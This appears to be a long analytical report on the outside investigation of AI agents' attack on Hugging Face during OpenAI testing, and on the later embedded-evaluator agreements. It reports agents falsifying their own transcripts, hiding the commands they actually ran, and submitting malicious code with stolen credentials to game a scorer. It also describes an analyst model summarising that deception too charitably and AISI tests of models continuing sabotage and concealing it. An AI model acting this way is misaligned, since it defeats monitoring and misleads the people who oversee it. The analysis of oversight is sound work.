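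In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed that the company give them a wider set of data, but said they were happy to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them to come back with questions about the data they already had.

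On that second visit, the investigators measured how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of the 15. A sample that small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, found the agent for 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which would mean the investigators had been missing more than two-thirds of the relevant activity.

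OpenAI invited the investigators back again and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, a slightly stronger claim than a sample of 100 can support.

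| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could tell OpenAI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned and what kinds of messages they sent, with a warning that most activity was probably missing |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | The order of events, how agents divided up the work, and that some had falsified parts of their own records |

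The investigators did not learn until after their first two visits that agents had altered parts of the transcripts, which were the main evidence for all the other findings. At that point they had also mistaken the name of the most important coordinating agent for a phase of a project.

The investigators' complaint about the data was effective partly because they put a number on the gap and OpenAI could check it. A general complaint about access would have been easier to dismiss. OpenAI also deserves credit for confirming a result that made its first selection of data look poor, and for then supplying most of what was missing. The terms the investigators describe did not oblige it to do so. If it had refused, they would have had to publish a much weaker report or none.

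### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI commented on drafts on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report came out on 26 August.

The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out one passage, about whether an agent expected a trick to work, because it was not among the 30 and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI also removed some context about how the unreleased model had been trained and used, some figures on the length of the transcripts, and parts of the methods.

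The report states at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If the company had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the cut, they would have had to warn readers in that statement. This is a useful protection against a company hiding both a fact and its removal. However, the investigators decide what counts as important, and the statement covers only the conclusions they reached, not records they never received or questions they had agreed not to ask.

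It also does not cover wording. The investigators say they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Such changes can soften a finding without removing any facts. METR had published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, so readers could see what had changed, but here the investigators describe the edits only in general terms. OpenAI saw several drafts of the investigators' report before it was published, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before the company published it the same day.

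### The investigators' admission

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They also worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say both concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

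Few reviewers are as frank as METR. It needed OpenAI's goodwill for future access, so the investigation only partly qualifies as an independent review. The worry about discouraging other companies from allowing outside reviews is less self-interested, since the public benefits from those reviews. But it also pushes a reviewer to soften criticism, and may be harder to resist because doing so can feel like serving safety.

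The footnote does not identify the judgement calls, so a reader who wants to correct for them has to guess whether they concerned a few adjectives or the decision to accept a redaction. The investigators' confidence in their conclusions is not strong evidence that they escaped bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that advisers greatly underestimated how far taking a client's side had shifted their valuations. Readers would have learned more from a list of the disputed passages with the reason for each decision, if OpenAI had agreed to its publication.

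The report's contents are better evidence in the investigators' favour. They stated the limits of OpenAI's data, specified what the company had excluded, and published findings that did not fit easily with the company's own account.

### Two reports on the same attack

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that most agents already had the right answer. A reader of the technical report alone could easily have concluded that the agents were just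 stealing an answer key.

The two accounts also differ over tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked an action's result or hidden what they were really running. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded results that agents had already faked. But OpenAI's wording would then give readers false reassurance, since a monitor reading those logs would still be misled. The investigators saw only small, obvious tests of the technique and found no successful attempt to rewrite past records.

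A third difference is between OpenAI's own two texts. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure.

Those signals resemble the warnings at NASA that did not reach top managers. According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the agents' activity crashed a service in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They had the service repaired, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

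It is unclear from this account whether anyone tried to pass the warning upwards, or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Outside investigators could have asked, but their scope did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident. When California sued OpenAI that November, the public still had to rely mainly on the company's version.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's 37-page technical report also omits the instructions the company gave the agents and the messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The report does quote a short note from May in which an agent asked for a missing file. The 91-page outside report describes the instructions and includes many more messages, and OpenAI's blog post also quotes several.

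### Was it independent?

Critics thought three people and six days on site were far too little for an incident of this size. They also objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI had set its limits, could cut its text and could decline to invite the same people next time. Some wanted investigators with legal powers like those of the American board that investigates air accidents. A Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI's investigation and promised changes seemed the least it could do.

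Defenders replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's word alone. The investigators thanked OpenAI and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Their footnote is a reason to discount that praise a little, but the company did hand over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still open.

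The critics are right about the label, but the work was valuable, as its defenders say. The outside report corrected the public story about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which a publicity exercise would not have done. It investigated the agents well, but nobody independent had investigated the company. The precedent also depended on OpenAI's goodwill at a time when the company badly needed to restore trust, and longer-term agreements on access came only that autumn.

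### AI models as analysts

Each transcript was very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Three people could not have read 1,300 of them in six days, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts, classify what the agents had done and pick out passages for people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

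The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but had to trust the model to a substantial extent. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of their 12 systematic searches, including one for agents evading security checks.

The investigators caught several mistakes in the model's work, some only after a while. One copy of the model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Results also depended heavily on how strictly the model applied a definition. The investigators reported that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria had given about 50%.

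One error looked more like bias. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised the episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second copy review the case. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

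The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They worried that its summaries were too charitable about deception or made the agents' teamwork seem more impressive than it was. They noticed no deliberate falsehoods but were not confident that they would have spotted one. When a transcript is too long to check, a person reading a fluent summary of it has little other evidence of what it contains.

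Reading a random sample by hand helps with common errors but not with rare events. If three of the 1,300 transcripts showed an agent seriously deceiving a person, investigators who read 30 complete transcripts chosen at random would have only about a 7% chance of seeing any of the three. They need the model to find such cases, and a biased model might describe exactly those cases as harmless. The report's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore deserves less confidence than its finding that hundreds joined the attack.

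*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the incident as a failed real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI. The record supports a narrower conclusion. OpenAI had not switched on its AI monitoring of models' reasoning for these tests, so the attack did not show that such monitoring fails. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it improved that system using what it had learned from the incident. The investigators said their work would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

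### Could a model deliberately undermine the work?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a more serious version of this problem in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It tested four Anthropic models in 297 simulated scenarios. In each, the model worked as a researcher inside an AI company, on tasks such as adjusting a future model's behaviour. AISI found no case in which a model began to sabotage the research unprompted.

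They then gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already started sabotaging the work, to see whether it would carry on or correct the damage. Claude Mythos Preview carried on in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its output contradicted its own reasoning by presenting the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

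The second test is relevant to the Hugging Face investigation because GPT-5.6 Sol spent days reading records of misbehaviour, some of it by copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues worried that this reading could make the model more likely to collude. But AISI did not test GPT-5.6 Sol in this work, and summarising another agent's transcript is different from continuing what appears to be one's own work. AISI's results give reason to check for deliberate distortion, but they do not show how likely it was here. AISI also found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

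### How far the comparison with a human conflict goes

An AI model that analyses its own copies' misconduct is in some ways like an employee who investigates colleagues. Both choose which evidence reaches the next person, and a charitable summary may hide the passage that would have contradicted it. In this case, the company under investigation also supplied the analyst. Readers would want to know if a human member of the team that caused an accident had written the first summary of the evidence, so Wijk and colleagues were right to tell their readers about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack.

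The comparison fails on motive, because GPT-5.6 Sol has no salary, shares or promotion at stake, and nobody has shown that it treats the reputation of its copies as its own interest. Its charitable summaries might come from a general tendency to accept the viewpoint of whatever it reads. Researchers could test this by giving it transcripts of similar misconduct by another company's agents. If its summaries were just as charitable, loyalty to its copies would be an unlikely explanation.

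The remedies differ too. Waiting periods, declarations of shareholdings and penalties for fraud have no obvious use against a model. Adding more analysts also helps less when they are copies of the same model, because they may all miss the same things, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. A model from another developer could be a more useful check, though OpenAI might well refuse to show a competitor's model the private reasoning of its own unreleased one.

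Researchers can test a model in ways they could never test an employee, such as by running it on the same transcript a hundred times or changing its instructions and comparing the answers. The investigators checked their reconstructed timeline against exact times for 20 actions, which they obtained from OpenAI. Future investigators could check a model's summaries in a similar way, by mixing in transcripts whose misconduct people have already documented and counting how often the model reports it. This would measure carelessness and a habit of charitable interpretation quite well, but a model that recognised the planted transcripts could report those honestly and still distort the rest.

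## Embedded evaluators and the dispute over access and editing, September to December 2026

The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and read what the company gave them. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. These evaluators can find problems that no published report mentions, but the company can limit what they see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the rest of the year negotiating those limits with them.

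### The September promises

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. According to Reuters, he thought they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", and within days the company said they should also have "editorial independence".

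OpenAI's conditions were that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. Under those conditions, an evaluator could have complete freedom to write, but only about a very narrow subject.

Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It left open how to carry out the evaluations, so the companies could sign without agreeing on access, editing or payment.

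Also in September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Evaluators would gain work and influence from such rules, but without them a company could punish a critical report by not inviting its authors back.

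Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, raised a more basic concern in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she pointed out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She thought the field could not develop safety standards if it had to rely on opaque judgement. Even if an evaluator had perfect access, other experts would therefore need to be able to check the evaluator's opinion against the evidence.

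### Trade secrets and the October negotiations

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. To prevent this, the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

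Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information about the company's safety work secret. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company proposes showing evaluators what it cannot show the public and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

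Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it said it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. This confirms part of the anonymous sources' account.

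The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models. In May, others had probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believed that neither group had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

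However, the proposed precautions would make evaluators less independent. An employee who watches an evaluator at work may overhear a colleague's complaint. An evaluator barred from working at a second company depends more on the first. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies tend to want to protect the details a reviewer needs to judge a risk.

### Anthropic's resident examiners

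By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one of Reuters' sources, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff could share information with them much as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic withheld the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it would generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really mattered.

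Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified, without revealing what they cover, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This was a gain for METR, which had worked under a veto it wanted removed in its reviews earlier that year.

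METR's two reports of 5 November do not show how well the new limits work. METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from its study of research speed, a much broader power than the one announced in October. The study took 11 weeks, so it must have begun before that announcement, and METR had probably agreed to older terms.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or refuse its examiners, whereas Anthropic selected and invited METR.

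Other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, was reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable, though it makes sense to test a new one before trusting it with secrets.

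### A summary with invisible gaps

METR and Redwood Research had each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to try out embedded evaluation. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public received only a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

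Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether its authors kept it short or the company cut it. METR and Redwood had accepted these terms and were open about them, and they expected greater transparency in future. The August report on Hugging Face had at least noted important redactions.

### Six agreements compared

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which allow the company to ask for delays.

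The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. It includes Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic had named in September as its first embedded evaluator. The AI company chose the evaluator in all six cases.

| Agreement | Access | Payment | Redaction | Delay or veto | May the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams | None, but free use of models | Narrow categories defined in advance | No veto | Yes, and it can dispute them |
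| Anthropic and Faculty | More limited than METR's, with details still open in September | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new firms | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, limited to agreed questions, models and periods | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request a delay and must confirm some staff statements | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions |
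| OpenAI and METR | Records and versions of a model from one large training run | None, but free use of models | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | Yes, if they are major |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay, and results on internal-only models stay private | Yes, if they meaningfully affect its conclusions |
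| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers and software inside OpenAI, to study models during training | Unclear | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | Yes, if they are major |

Where an agreement's own terms are unclear, the table relies on the general practice that OpenAI described to Reuters.

Altman had promised the evaluators employee-like access, but they did not get it, as Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

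Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already made the commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against the company, but Transluce, which has none, also described its access as well short of an employee's.

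Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of a team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI may screen Transluce's team members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate reasons, since it would be foolish to give strangers source code without any checks. But the evaluators have no matching right to screen the OpenAI staff who decide on redactions, some of whom presumably own shares in the company.

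The scope of the evaluators' work may matter more than its staffing. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Hugging Face investigation had the same gap. The evaluators may therefore learn a great deal about the models without being able to tell whether a manager ignored a warning.

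Transluce's agreement has the most unusual combination of terms. Its staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish those results, so the public may learn the least about the most advanced system. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee, so an outside evaluator can tell directors about a problem without going through Altman.

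### When the company must confirm what its staff say

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

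Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo can ask for the system's logs, and if they show the gap, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the logs fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the account.

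The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a published report would make their remarks look like established facts. METR's 2025 checklist for Anthropic also relied on the company's written answers, but METR then tested them in a private interview. Apollo instead uses the company's answer to decide whether to tell readers what the employee said.

A request for confirmation could also expose the source. OpenAI authorises the employees Apollo may talk to, and Infobae reports that formal conversations must go on record, so the company could often work out who had mentioned the monitoring gap. After the October dismissals, staff had reason to take that risk seriously. A list of approved contacts makes it clearer who may speak, one of the points disputed in those dismissals, but it doesn't help an engineer who is not on it and whose complaint is about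 the person who wrote the list.

### Apollo's protest in December

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. He said the company had interpreted the assessment's scope as covering only one part of one model's training. Infobae reported that outside experts had told TechCrunch that Apollo could not credibly judge on that basis whether OpenAI's systems pursued the goals their makers intended.

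Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, that they had contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more access.

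The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. The part of training in question was a reinforcement learning run, which Chen confirmed was the largest OpenAI had done. The accounts differ on whether Apollo's access will start with that run or be limited to it.

The answer matters because Apollo had agreed to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
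2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one training run are good evidence about the first claim, but only for that run. They cannot establish the third claim, because internal use involves different tasks and often different models. Apollo had planned to report on training first and on the other three claims later, so Chen's "initial" access could be enough for the first report. But Apollo has no guarantee that OpenAI will approve more access for the second.

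Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be an honest result, and the agreement allows Apollo to list questions it could not assess. It would also harm OpenAI less than a bad finding, which gives the company little reason to widen the scope.

By 5 December neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI had not said what was inaccurate in Meinke's statement. Talks were continuing, and there was no date for Apollo's final report. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had put safety into practice, but that does not answer the question of access. METR, Transluce and Goodfire declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond.

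Meinke and Chen both had a stake in how the public saw an unfinished negotiation. Apollo's request and OpenAI's reply would be better evidence than either man's description of them. Still, few evaluators have taken the risk Meinke took when he publicly criticised a company whose cooperation his colleagues still needed.

### What evaluators stand to lose

Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". Evaluators cannot buy an unreleased model, and Apollo Research's work depends heavily on access to such models. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that Apollo did for OpenAI's system card, including tests on pre-release versions. If a company stopped inviting Apollo, Apollo would lose much of what it studies.

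METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for this work, but free computing is also worth money. The computing METR and Redwood used in the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of what donors had recently committed to METR, so METR could probably have managed without it. But METR says its general research and engineering also use access and computing that companies provide, so its dependence goes somewhat beyond single investigations.

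Goodfire has a more direct commercial interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire's owners want independence, but they also know how valuable a friendly relationship with OpenAI could become. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It could still make models safer, but it is a weak basis for reassuring the public.

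Faculty's parent, Accenture, advises businesses that use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

Donors and families can also create ties. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. The grants went to METR's parent organisation four years before these agreements, and METR has since published criticism of Anthropic. A reader of METR's reports on Anthropic could reasonably want to know about the connection, though it does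 not show bias.

The prospect of a future job may be the hardest conflict of interest to control, because AI companies and evaluators look for people with the same rare skills. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The studies of credit analysts and patent examiners suggest that cooling-off periods are more useful than disclosures, if they are long enough and cover the company the evaluator assessed.

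Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's six embedded staff work separately from colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but does little to protect METR's judgement, because all of METR would suffer if Anthropic withdrew its cooperation. Transluce has an independence policy and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If Apollo and OpenAI had kept a public list like this, much of the December argument would have been unnecessary.

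Even with these policies, anyone assessing an AI company's internal models depends on someone for access. The remaining question is whether the company has to be the one that provides it.

### Other ways to choose an evaluator

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued that OpenAI's dismissals showed how risky self-policing is. A government assessor is the most obvious alternative, since it draws no salary from the industry and is not seeking a contract.

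Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded and has no financial tie to the companies it tests, but it could not finish an important check in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute lacked the access it needed to verify the final version, so the public had to take the company's word that the fix worked.

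Governments also have interests. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome an alarming report, and an official with a policy to defend can soften a finding, as the editing of American climate reports shows. A government assessor would need legal power to demand models and records, and protection from its own superiors.

A third party could also assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. There are too few qualified evaluators for assignment to offer much variety, so its main benefit might be a standard contract. At present OpenAI can agree to different terms with Transluce and Apollo, each of which bargains alone. An assigning body could require the same minimum access and right to disclose redactions for every evaluator, so that none could win work by accepting less. The companies would have to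 fund the body without controlling it, and a law would probably have to require them to admit the evaluators it sent.

METR has tried a more modest change that needs no new law. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals instead of before each launch. No product has to wait for the result, so there is less pressure to hurry or to reassure. Comparing companies could also embarrass one that shared much less than its competitors. But each participant had to approve the release of its own non-public information, and a company that disliked the first report could decline to join the next.
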